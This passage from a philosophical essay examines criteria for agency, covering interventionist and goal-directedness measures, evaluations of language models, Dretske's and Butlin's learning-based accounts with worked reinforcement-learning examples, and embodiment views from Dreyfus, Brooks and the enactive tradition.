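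### Changing what an action does

Moving the milk is an intervention, and Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agency in terms of interventions in *Discovering Agents*. They count a system as an agent if it would adopt a different policy were its actions to affect the world differently. They argue that looking only at behaviour can mislead, because a rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, yet it would be no bigger if the pipe were wider. They fault Orseau and colleagues' approach for considering only what a system actually does, since such a rock could then be classified as an agent.

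Their example is a mouse on the middle square of three. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Choosing left gives it only 0.30. If the cheese starts appearing mostly on the left, a mouse that wants cheese should switch to going left, provided it has had a chance to learn of the change. It should also switch if the cheese stays where it was but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way three times in four, because going left is then more likely to take it to the right. A mouse that merely liked turning right would keep trying to turn right in both cases.

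The thermostat fails this test because it would keep switching the heater on in the cold even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would work that way, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They reach a similar conclusion about most systems trained by reward, because the training process adapts to the effects of actions but the policy generally doesn't once it is frozen.

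A language model's parameters are frozen too, but one can tell it that the milk has moved. Kenton and colleagues accept telling a human about a change as a fair way to inform them. Whether the news changes the model's policy depends on what "policy" means. If it means the complete rule from every possible input to an output, the policy stays the same, because the rule already covered that input. The policy may well change if it means how the system goes about this particular errand. The second reading is closer to how one would treat a person, who can go to a different shelf without their character changing.

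### How well a goal predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask for a degree and not a yes or no. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, says how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues some utility function than by guessing at random. One first picks the utility function, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. For each level of success that the system could have, one then constructs the most random policy that achieves it, so as to assume nothing else about the system. The score comes from whichever of these policies predicts best. For a single decision with *n* options, it is

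max<sub>*p*</sub> E[log *p*(decision | what the system observes) − log(1/*n*)]

where E is the average over what the system really does, and *p* ranges over the constructed policies. Take a mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction also says 80%, and its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5, about −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's score. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

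A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because MacDermott and colleagues measure how unlikely the result is to be an accident. Easy goals produce low scores for the same reason. If milk stood on every shelf, finding some would be little evidence that a robot was looking for it. When the researchers enlarged the goal region in a small grid world with a cliff, the score for pursuing that goal fell even though the policies remained optimal.

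The score also depends on what one measures. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any outcome it can't affect, so a chatbot whose shopping plan nobody reads scores zero for getting milk into the kitchen. If one instead measures whether it is directed towards the text it writes, a deterministic model automatically gets the highest score, because some utility function always rewards exactly the text it produced. This is the same problem as with Dennett's lectern, and MacDermott and colleagues accept that one would learn little about a language model this way. They avoid the problem by measuring effects outside the system's own outputs, but someone still has to think of the right ones.

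Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. A mouse going after a piece of cheese might want that piece or any cheese, and it is unclear whether cream cheese or a legal title to the cheese would satisfy it. In a grocery shop with many kinds of cheese, there are even more possible goals. They add that the causal models behind measures of goal-directedness assume one agent in an indifferent environment. If two mice compete, what one should do depends on its guess about the other, and the calculation soon becomes intractable.

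The second point seriously limits what anyone can calculate for a busy shop. The first proves less than Rajcic and Søgaard want it to. A person who goes out for milk may not have decided whether semi-skimmed would do, but they still went for milk and not for a newspaper. An experiment can distinguish those two goals even if no experiment could list everything that would satisfy the shopper.

### Testing language models

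When a language model does a task badly, it may lack the ability or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they score it as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

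Suppose a model would build a 15 cm tower by choosing at random and an 18 cm tower by using its abilities fully. If it builds a 17 cm tower, it scores 2/3, because it gained 2 of the 3 cm available to it. A clumsy model can still score 1 if it builds as tall a tower as its abilities allow.

The tasks involved three to five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements that it could repeat any number of times. In another, it had to divide blocks of known height into two towers as close in height as possible. In a third, it had to build those towers while the program replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted passages from Wikipedia as distractions. The last task combined all of these demands. To estimate what each model could do, Everitt and colleagues tested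 the component skills separately, such as estimating the height of one block, and then simulated how a model with those skills would perform if it used them fully.

Researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came so close that the data can't establish whether they did. The most common failing was taking too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks, which suggests that the score measures a fairly stable property. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its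 performance slightly, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

Everitt and colleagues describe this as a question of how motivated the models are. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, objects to language that implies beliefs, preferences and goals when a study has only observed behaviour. The behaviour here may have a more ordinary explanation, because developers often train models to keep answers short and finish promptly. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such training could conflict with careful measurement. A model that stopped early might be balancing two objectives, or it might have no objective and simply be reproducing a learned habit of brief answers. Its score would be the same in either case.

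The method works only for tasks that divide neatly into parts, and it assumes that a small task requires less goal-directedness than a large one. The study also excluded models trained to reason at length before answering, because they often invented the environment's replies. The results therefore describe a generation of models that developers have since replaced.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues studied both behaviour and what happens inside the network. They had the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B move through text mazes towards a goal square. Rotating or reflecting a maze did not significantly affect its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But when they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked it up in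 17% of runs, though it was now useless, and three quarters of the model's wrong moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress from games in its training data. An observer who saw only the runs with doors would have overestimated how consistently the model pursued the goal square.

They then trained a second, small network to read the maze from the model's internal activity. It recovered about 70% of the squares, but the positions of the model and the goal were somewhat blurred. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right according to the recovered map. Many errors may therefore have come from a poor map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because two imperfect maps will sometimes agree by chance, and simple attempts to alter the internal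 activity did not reliably change what the model did.

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) provide stronger causal evidence in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*. They gave a coding model lists of small jobs, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome, and found 122 components of the network whose combined output indicated which job came next. Three tokens before the model began writing the relevant code, they could correctly describe the job from this output about 90% of the time. When they copied the output into the model's run on a program in another language, the model usually wrote different code for the same job. So the state comes before the behaviour, helps to produce it, and leaves open how to carry it out, much as Bratman's intentions do. According to Sen Sharma and colleagues, the network repeatedly works out the goal from the instructions and what it has written so far, rather than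 holding on to it as a person might.

The result matters for anyone who, like Block, thinks a goal has to be something inside the system. But Sen Sharma and colleagues also report that models of this size don't robustly keep to a goal when they meet obstacles, and Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow thought that pursuing a goal consisted entirely in correcting for disturbances. A system can apparently have an inner state that steers it towards an outcome and still be poor at reaching it when something goes wrong.

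In all these tests, the models were given their goals. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that could choose which goals to pursue. Most either kept exploiting one solution or performed surprisingly poorly, while people explored gradually and differed more from one another. Pursuing an assigned goal and choosing a worthwhile one seem to be separate abilities.

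### Where the system ends

Each of these methods requires first deciding what counts as the system. In Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, the stick may belong to the person or to the surroundings, depending on the activity. Abel and colleagues argue that the need to draw this boundary makes agency relative to a frame of reference. Setting the frame also requires choosing the causal variables that show whether an action originates in the system, a principle for telling meaningful goals from silly ones, and a standard for which changes in behaviour count as adapting. They conclude that no measurement of agency makes sense without such choices, which they call arbitrary.

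Abel and colleagues are right that where one draws a system's boundary can change whether it counts as an agent. Suppose the tool-using model is running its errand when a fault in the shop's website makes the "add to basket" button empty the basket. If the system is just the network making a single calculation, the fault doesn't change how it turns text into token scores. If the system also includes the network's program and the record of the errand so far, the empty basket appears in its next input, and it may try another button. If the system also includes the company that trains the model, engineers may retrain the model to cope with such faults. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the single calculation isn't an agent, and the company and its model together probably are one. Whether the model with its program and record is an agent depends on what it does after the basket empties.

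The answer can depend on a frame of reference without being arbitrary. A train's speed depends on the frame, but once someone has chosen the platform as the frame, the speed is a matter of fact. Similarly, once we decide that the system is the model in its loop, we can break the button and watch what happens. Abel and colleagues' argument is philosophical, and they say a formal proof is still to come. Their argument about goals relies on the fact that the same behaviour fits many reward functions, including one that gives zero for everything. They note that this holds when nobody intervenes. Moving the milk is an intervention, and it would rule out "drive to shelf 14" as the goal regardless of the observer's preferences.

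Some judgements also hold under any sensible choice of boundary. A rock rolling down a hill won't change course to suit a new destination unless the boundary includes somebody pushing it. Likewise, the chatbot that only prints a shopping plan can't go to another shop when the first one is shut. If the boundary includes its user, the pair can find another shop, but the user does the walking.

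## Must an agent learn from the effects of its outputs?

The philosopher Fred Dretske, who set out his theory in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) and several articles, thought that a system's history matters to whether it is an agent. For him, an action is behaviour that thought controls, and thought can control behaviour only in a system that has learned. Suppose two robots fetch milk in exactly the same way, but one learned how over many trips, while an engineer wrote every step of the other's program. Someone who only watched them would have no reason to call just one of them an agent, but Dretske would have a reason, because only the first learned to fetch milk.

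Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates the theory with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Whenever a red pellet is in view, the bird's visual system enters a certain state. The bird pecks at a few pellets while exploring, finds that they taste good, and comes to peck whenever it is in that state. Its pecking is now an action, because it meets three conditions:

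1. An internal state of the bird correlates with something in its environment, in this case red pellets.
2. The bird learns to produce a certain output, pecking, when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state correlates with red pellets.

If the state had correlated with red gravel, pecking would have brought no reward and the habit would not have formed. So what the state indicates helps explain why the bird pecks. Dretske distinguishes the triggering cause of a movement, such as the sight of this particular pellet, from its structuring cause, which explains why that sight leads to pecking and not to something else. He holds that the state comes to represent red pellets through learning, and is willing to say that the bird then believes there are red pellets in front of it.

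### Learning from correct answers

Butlin objects that the theory lets in too much. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, sorts images into 1,000 categories. It learned by supervised learning, in which every training example comes with its correct answer. Each round of training went as follows:

1. A program drew an image from the training set, such as a picture of a panda, and gave it to the network.
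2. The network assigned a probability to each category.
3. The program supplied the correct label.
4. An algorithm adjusted the network's parameters slightly, to make that label more probable in future.

After many rounds of training, pictures of pandas produced a distinctive pattern of activity in AlexNet, and that pattern caused the output "panda". Training preserved this link because the pattern correlated with pandas, so AlexNet meets Dretske's conditions as well as the bird does. This would probably have surprised Dretske, who wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible because nothing artificial could be a product of learning.

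Butlin finds it implausible that AlexNet is even a very simple agent, because it doesn't pursue any goal. It performs a function, but so does a heart, which is not an agent. He also points out that during training, the label AlexNet gave one image had no effect on which image came next, so it could never learn to choose labels for their effect on later images.

### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, the system receives a description of its current situation, called a state, and produces an output. It then receives a reward, which is a number, and a new state that depends partly on its output. Nobody tells it which output would have been correct. Butlin's main example is DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score. DQN could detect after each move whether the score had changed, but a move that scores no points may still be needed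 to reach a place with many points.

DQN deals with this by estimating a quantity called *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward it can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and continues from there. It chooses the action with the highest estimate. After each action, it compares its old estimate with what it has just found out. The difference is the temporal-difference error:

*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

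Here *R* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new state, and *a*′ is the action that currently looks best in that state. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The system then moves its old estimate part of the way towards the new one, and the learning rate sets how far.

Suppose a robot learns the errand in this way, with γ at 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.5. The errand has two steps, "go to the shop" and "carry it home", and the only reward is 1 point when the milk is in the fridge. Both estimates start at 0, so the robot first sets out by chance. Going to the shop earns nothing and leads to a step whose value is still 0, so its own estimate stays at 0. Carrying the milk home earns the point and ends the errand. The error is 1 − 0 = 1, and adding half of it raises the estimate for "carry it home" to 0.5.

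On the second trip, going to the shop again earns nothing, but it now leads to a step with a value of 0.5. The error is

0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45

and half of it raises "go to the shop" to 0.225.

| | "Go to the shop" | "Carry it home" |
|---|---|---|
| Before any trips | 0 | 0 |
| After the first trip | 0 | 0.5 |
| After the second trip | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After the third trip | 0.45 | 0.875 |

Now suppose the robot could instead stay on its charger, which gives an immediate reward of 0.1 and ends the errand. A system that considered only immediate reward would never leave the charger. After two trips, this robot prefers to go to the shop, although it has never received a reward for going there.

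Butlin calls such behaviour instrumental and bases his repair of Dretske's theory on it. An agent must learn to produce some of its outputs selectively, and that learning must be sensitive to what the outputs make possible later. AlexNet fails this requirement. Systems for bandit problems generally fail it too. For example, a program that learns which of three adverts gets the most clicks learns from reward, but its choice of advert doesn't change the situation it faces next. The bird doesn't clearly pass if it learns only to peck at pellets in front of it, since the taste follows at once, but real birds also learn where to go for food.

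The repair also bears on whether a machine can fail by any standard other than its users'. Many philosophers of biology think a heart can malfunction by a standard of its own, since hearts exist because past hearts pumped blood. Butlin argues that learning can create standards in a similar way. If a process selects a system's outputs for their contribution to reward over a whole episode, the system has a goal of its own and can fail to meet it, whatever an onlooker wants. But that standard may differ from the user's. When this robot brings milk to an owner who asked for eggs, it fails by her standard even though it did what its training rewarded.

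### Habit and foresight

The robot in the example stores one number for each step and no information about where the step leads, so its method is model-free. A model-based system also learns what follows from its actions. Butlin describes a model-based algorithm called R-Max, which keeps one table of estimates of which state will follow each action in each state, and another of the reward in each state. To choose an action, R-Max works through every possible sequence of actions up to a fixed length and takes the first action in the most rewarding one.

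The two methods produce different results when the household gives up milk after the third trip, so that bringing it home no longer earns anything. On the next trip, the model-free robot raises its value for going to the shop from 0.45 to about 0.62, because "carry it home" still has its old value of 0.875 when the robot arrives. The robot then carries the milk home, gets no reward, and lowers "carry it home" to about 0.44. It makes several more wasted trips before both values approach 0. A model-based robot could stop immediately if someone changed the entry for milk in its reward table, because it recalculates the value of the trip each time.

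Psychologists draw a similar distinction between habitual and "goal-directed" control, using "goal-directed" more narrowly than usual. Both robots meet Butlin's condition, the model-free one by passing credit back from the fridge to the shop and the model-based one by looking ahead from the shop to the fridge. But Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that systems which search ahead with a model can also do something one may reasonably call acting for reasons. They represent facts that count in favour of an action, given their goals, and act on those facts. This is close to Davidson's account of a reason, with the reward table in place of the desire and the table of consequences in place of the belief.

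In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung replies that calculating outcomes is not enough for acting for a reason. When a person reaches for a cup, their brain may calculate the outcomes of possible arm movements using representations that the person can neither experience nor think about. If calculating outcomes were enough, these hidden calculations might count as the person's reasons. Dung therefore asks that the system have beliefs of its own. These must combine with one another and with different motives, change in light of new evidence, and have some internal structure, typically with parts that stand for objects or properties. He also asks that the system be able to consider its reasons as reasons and endorse or reject them.

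R-Max has nothing like this second ability. Dung allows that some current or near-future model-based systems might have beliefs in his sense, and he leaves open whether there are less sophisticated ways of acting for reasons. The arm movements show that a calculation can guide behaviour without giving the whole system a reason. But requiring reflection as well seems excessive, because a dog that goes to the kitchen for its dinner appears to have a reason to go there, though it probably never assesses that reason.

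Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, challenge the assumption that purposeful behaviour requires planning. They compare model-free learning with fast, automatic human thinking and model-based learning with slow deliberation. Someone who brakes when a child runs into the road hasn't compared possible futures, but most people would still say she braked on purpose.

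In *Agency as a functional kind* (*Mind and Language*, 2026), Davoody Beni takes nearly the opposite view. He proposes that the essential property of an agent, the one that explains its other features, is the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of its actions, which represent what would happen if it did one thing or another. He intends the definition to cover both living and artificial systems. It fits the model-based robot well, but the model-free robot is harder to classify. Its numbers are estimates of how much reward each available action would bring, including actions it doesn't take, but they don't represent milk, shops or fridges. If such an estimate counts as a model of an outcome, the definition excludes little that Butlin includes. If it doesn't, the driver's braking may not be the kind of behaviour that makes her an agent, even though it is among the most useful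 things she does.

### How language models learn

Training a language model to predict the next token resembles AlexNet's training, except that the text supplies the correct answers. Suppose a training text reads "We need milk, eggs and coffee", and the network gives "tea" the highest probability after "and". The next input still contains "coffee", because the prediction doesn't change the text. During this training, the network's outputs never affect its inputs, so it can't learn to exploit such effects. Butlin concludes that models with only this training are not agents.

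This is easy to overlook because the model's outputs do go back into its input once people start using it. If an engineer connects it to a shop's website, every line it writes can change what it reads next. By Butlin's standard it still isn't an agent, because it didn't learn to write those lines for their effects. It might have learned to consider which words could come later, but he argues that this wouldn't be enough if it did so only to predict the next word better.

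He does see a possible route from prediction to agency. A chatbot that is good at predicting how people reply could estimate how a conversation would go after each message it might send. If it could also evaluate those outcomes and choose its words accordingly, it would be acting instrumentally in the model-based way. By the same reasoning, a system that can predict the consequences of an order must also use those predictions to choose which order to place.

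OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, on people's judgements of its replies. Whether this training meets Butlin's condition depends on what counts as one output. If the whole reply is one output, the training is a bandit problem, because the model writes a reply, receives a score and moves on to an unrelated request. If each token is an output, each output affects the next input, and training can favour an opening sentence because it leads to a better ending. Butlin treats the whole sentence as the output of a translation program, which suggests that he would count a chatbot's whole reply as one output.

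Even on the more generous reading, the model learns to influence only its own text. A chatbot trained this way might learn to begin a shopping plan with a list of meals because that makes the rest of the plan better. It might also learn to ask who drinks coffee if the people who score replies like questions, but not because the answer would help it write a better plan in its next message.

In 2025 and 2026, developers also used reinforcement learning to train language models on tasks that take many steps with software tools. In a programming task, for example, the model might read files, run a program, see an error message and edit the code. Each command affects what the model reads next, and the reward may come only at the end, if the finished code passes its tests. In one common method, the model attempts the same task several times, and training then makes the tokens in the more successful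 attempts more probable.

Training a language model by rewarding successful attempts resembles an older technique called Monte Carlo control, in which a system averages the total reward that followed each action over many complete episodes and then favours the actions with the highest averages. Butlin counts Monte Carlo control as sufficient for agency, although the system doesn't represent which states its actions lead to. By the same reasoning, a language model meets his condition if it learns to read the error message before editing because attempts that included this step succeeded more often.

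Training a model on the effects of its outputs does not make everything it writes an action. Butlin holds that a system becomes an agent gradually, as this kind of learning explains more of its outputs. A model trained both to predict human text and through rewards may check the stock list because checking led to success in training, and write "Happy to help!" because people often write that. It is also unclear how far the first kind of explanation extends to new tasks. A model rewarded for repairing software may still check before committing when it orders groceries, but its training never included a successful grocery order.

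Shea (2026) argues in *Representation and Agency* that systems become more agentive as they develop better ways of keeping their representations consistent and their behaviour united in purpose, a further requirement that he thinks accounts of AI agency have largely overlooked. Training a network to predict text does little to encourage this, since the texts come from people who disagree with one another and want different things. Training on long tasks encourages it more, because a model that abandons its approach halfway through will usually get no reward.

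### Does it have to be learning?

Developers often freeze a system's parameters after training. If agents are systems that can learn to act instrumentally, a newly built system is already an agent and a frozen one no longer is. Butlin prefers to say that a frozen system remains an agent, because its outputs still result from the right kind of process. This fits how we ordinarily judge people, who still act when they rely on old skills. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, question the field's habit of treating learning as finding the solution to a task rather than as adaptation. Anyone who thinks agents must keep adapting will give less weight to a frozen system's past learning.

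Butlin's emphasis on history has the strange consequence that a system could behave exactly like an agent without being one. Engineers could record everything that a reward-trained robot does and use supervised learning to train a second robot to copy it. Butlin would say that only the original was an agent, even if the copy behaved identically. The instrumental value of going to the shop explains why the original goes there, but it explains the copy's behaviour only through the recordings. Language models can learn to use tools in much the same way, from transcripts of successful attempts. Butlin also accepts that a perfect replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent. Many people would reject the theory for that reason, since the replica could set off for the shop and explain why it was going.

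Daniel Dennett raised a related objection to Dretske in *Ways of Establishing Harmony* (1991). As Butlin reports, Dennett questioned why the link between a situation, an internal state and a behaviour has to come from learning when evolution or design could establish it just as well. An obvious answer is that thermostats would then be agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin finds this answer unsatisfying and suggests adding that an agent must have some independence from what its designers knew. He admits there is more to say, but grants Dretske the point to discuss other matters.

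The objection is stronger for evolved behaviour than Butlin's formal definition allows. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest without having learned to, and later gets more food. Evolution preserved this behaviour because of that benefit, much as reward preserved the robot's trips to the shop. Butlin himself writes that having a goal requires a history "of learning or selection of a particular kind", so the cuckoo could have a goal without having learned the behaviour.

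Systems whose behaviour was designed are harder to judge. A robot whose engineer programmed an efficient route through a maze produces instrumental outputs, but the engineer did all the selecting, and the robot will be stuck if someone moves a wall. Learning would help it then, but so would a map it could update and a program that searches the map for a new route, both of which an engineer could supply. Butlin denies that a system is an agent if it plans with a model supplied by its programmer, because it has little autonomy. Yet the robot with the map could find a route its engineer never thought of, while a model-free robot that no longer updates its estimates might keep driving into the wall. If independence from the designer is what matters, learning is only one way to get it.

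## Does an agent need a body, or a life to maintain?

Some philosophers think an agent has to keep itself in existence and have goals that arise from doing so. On this view, even a robot that finds routes its engineer never thought of is not an agent, because its motors, battery and errand all come from other people. A more familiar claim is that an agent needs a physical body, which the robot has and the chatbot lacks. These are different requirements. An industrial robot arm has a body but does nothing to keep itself going, while a computer simulation can contain patterns that continually rebuild themselves without having a body in the ordinary sense.

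### Dreyfus on skill

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued, most famously in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), that human intelligence depends on having a body. He was criticising programs that applied hand-written rules to a store of facts. A learner driver may follow a rule to change gear at a certain speed, but an experienced driver responds to the slope, the traffic and the sound of the engine all at once, and usually can't state a rule that covers them. Dreyfus called this unreflective skill "coping". He drew on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty.

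A programmer writing rules for shopping might begin with "walk to the shelf and take the milk", then add an exception for when another customer is in the way. That exception needs its own exceptions, for a customer who is about to move or one who can't reach the top shelf. The program also has to work out which of its thousands of rules matter at the moment, and if that takes more rules, it has to work out which of those matter too. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because their bodies, after years of standing, reaching and making way for others, already respond to what is relevant.

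According to Barandiaran and Almendros, people eventually accepted that machines could play chess and do other tasks with fixed rules, but couldn't hold an open conversation, comfort someone with humour or go to the grocery shop. Language models upset this division because they can explain jokes and adapt a translation to its context without having a body. Dreyfus's objection to hand-written rules doesn't directly apply to a network that learns from examples. Arguably, such networks even support his view, because their skill isn't a list of explicit rules either.

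Dreyfus's argument was also about competence. A toddler copes badly in a supermarket but can still act. If he was right, a system without a body would be bad at shopping, but it could still be an agent.

### Brooks and the world as its own model

In the 1980s, a typical mobile robot took in sensor readings, built a model of its surroundings, used the model to make a plan and then moved. By the time the plan was ready, someone might have walked in front of the robot. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, rejected this sequence and divided a robot's control system into activities that ran in parallel, each with its own connection from perception to action. Jordanous (2020), in *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical study of Brooks's paper, notes that Brooks also wanted to do without the specially prepared rooms where researchers tested robots. His robots worked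 unsupervised in ordinary offices.

Brooks called the design the subsumption architecture. A simple version has three layers:

1. The lowest layer steers the robot away from obstacles.
2. The second makes it wander by choosing a new heading from time to time.
3. The third makes it explore by choosing a distant place to go to.

Each layer consists of small programs, each with only a few possible states. All the layers receive sensor readings and run at the same time, with no central program controlling them. A higher layer controls a lower one by replacing its inputs or blocking its outputs. For example, when the exploring layer has chosen a destination, it replaces the random headings from the wandering layer with its own. The obstacle layer keeps running, so the robot still swerves if a trolley rolls into its path. Engineers build and test the lowest layer first, then add the others, so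 a robot with an unfinished top layer can already move about safely.

Herbert, a robot from Brooks's laboratory, used this approach to collect empty drinks cans. One part of the system drove it towards tables, and another moved its arm when the wheels had stopped. The hand closed whenever something interrupted an infrared beam between its fingers, and the arm withdrew once the hand had closed on something. Each part detected the results of the others' actions through sensors instead of receiving messages from them. If someone put a can between the robot's fingers, the robot took it and carried on as if it had found the can itself.

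Brooks wrote that "the world is its own best model", in a passage that the website A History of AI quotes. A robot that senses an office directly doesn't depend on a stored map, which goes out of date when someone moves a chair. Brooks didn't manage to remove every assumption from his robots, and perhaps he didn't need to. The robot Herbert's hand, for instance, worked only because things that came between its fingers were usually worth grasping. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) argued more broadly that the design of computers had influenced how researchers understood thought, and that biological intelligence was completely different.

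Herbert seems a better candidate for agency than a chatbot, because it corrected its course and the results of its movements affected what it did next. But it couldn't have accepted a request for milk, eggs and coffee, since a system with little memory and no symbols is badly suited to understanding language or carrying out a long plan. Dreyfus approved of Brooks's rejection of internal models, but complained that the robots responded only to fixed features of their surroundings, whereas what is relevant to a person changes with the situation. Brooks had shown that a robot could do a good deal without a detailed internal model, but this doesn't mean that a system needs a robot's body to act.

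### What a body adds

A shop keeps changing while a robot in it computes what to do. If a trolley is rolling towards the robot, a perfect plan that takes ten seconds to compute comes too late. Many of the robot's actions can't be undone, such as breaking an egg. Its sensors constantly register the effects of its movements, and its location determines what it can see and reach. Some philosophers also expect a body to give a robot's words their meaning, but that is a claim about grounding rather than agency.

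People with locked-in syndrome show how little movement an agent needs. They are conscious, but because of damage to the brainstem they can usually move only their eyes and eyelids. The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a book, *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly* (1997), by blinking. An assistant recited the alphabet, and he blinked at the letter he wanted. He could have ordered milk the same way, and he would clearly have been the one ordering it.

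An agent may not need to move. In 2006 the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and his colleagues asked a woman who seemed to be in a vegetative state to imagine playing tennis. A brain scan showed activity like that of healthy volunteers given the same instruction. If the researchers were right to conclude that she was doing as they asked, she carried out an instruction without moving.

These cases count against the claim that agents must be able to move about and handle things, but they don't show that an agent could have no body. Bauby had a heartbeat, could feel discomfort and had spent more than forty years walking and talking before his stroke. Someone who thinks bodies matter can say that his earlier life gave him the abilities he was still using, or that he remained a living thing with needs.

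A program that learns to play computer games, like DQN, has no such history. The character it controls is in a particular place, and every move affects what appears on the screen next. The clock may keep running while the program calculates, and a lost life may stay lost until the game ends. Software can therefore have everything on the list, and so, to some extent, can a tool-using model when it buys groceries that the shop won't take back.

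Yet the programmers can restart the game whenever they like, and training usually depends on thousands or millions of restarts. The program itself comes to no harm when its character dies. A grocery robot that knocks over a display can't restart the shop, but it too may be unaffected. If a body matters to agency for some reason beyond speed, feedback and location, it is plausibly that living bodies can die and must act to stay alive.

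### Three conditions for agency

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde begin with what existing definitions share, which is roughly that an agent is a system that does something by itself, in an environment, according to some goal or norm. They derive three conditions from this description and argue that each is necessary, and all three together sufficient, for a minimal kind of agency. Their approach is part of the enactive tradition, which explains minds by how living things maintain themselves through their activity.

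The first condition, individuality, is that the system must distinguish itself from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a pen form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. A clock's parts are physically attached, but they make up a clock only because people use them to tell the time. If every system needed an observer to mark it out, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that some things must mark themselves out. They say robots usually count as single things only because their parts are attached and the whole is useful to somebody.

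The second condition is interactional asymmetry, which means that the system must be the active source of what it does. Identifying whether the system or its environment supplies the energy doesn't establish this, because a gliding bird is acting even though the wind supplies most of the energy. Measuring whether changes in one predict changes in the other doesn't establish it either. Someone diving into the sea and someone falling off a cliff are physically very similar for most of the way down, though only the diver is acting.

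Barandiaran and colleagues therefore look for control over the conditions of the interaction. They write

d*S*/d*t* = *F*<sub>*Q*</sub>(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*<sub>*Q*</sub>(*S*, *E*)

Δ*p* = *H*<sub>*T*</sub>(*S*)

*S* is the state of the system and *E* the state of its environment. In the first two equations, each affects how the other changes, under a set of conditions *Q*. In the third, the system changes *p*, part of those conditions, for some period *T*. A diver uses her muscles to move from solid ground into free fall, and gravity then pulls her down. Someone who slips undergoes the same change in conditions without bringing it about. An agent makes such changes repeatedly, but not necessarily all the time.

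Barandiaran (2025) points out in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* that a whispered word carries about a billionth of a joule and can set millions of people moving to another country. Pushing them there would take between 10<sup>9</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> joules. But the radio signal that starts a grocery robot also carries far less energy than the robot's motors use, so a large difference in energy can't be enough for agency.

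The third condition, normativity, is that the system must regulate its interactions by a norm of its own. An agent can fail at what it is doing, whereas a planet can't fail to follow the law of gravity. The standard for failure has to come from the way the system is organised, not just from an onlooker's judgement. Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases.

| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the active source? | Does the interaction serve its own norm? | Agent? |
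|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| A cell that passively gains or loses water | Yes | No | Yes, if this benefits the cell | No |
| A person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The verdicts are about particular interactions. The person with the tremor is still an agent when she reaches for a cup.

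### A bacterium and a sugar gradient

The bacterium meets all three conditions because they support one another. Its chemical reactions produce the enzymes and other components that those same reactions need, as well as the membrane that holds them together. Any of these processes would soon run down on its own. The bacterium is an individual because its processes form a network that keeps itself going, so its boundary doesn't depend on anyone's decision about where to draw it.

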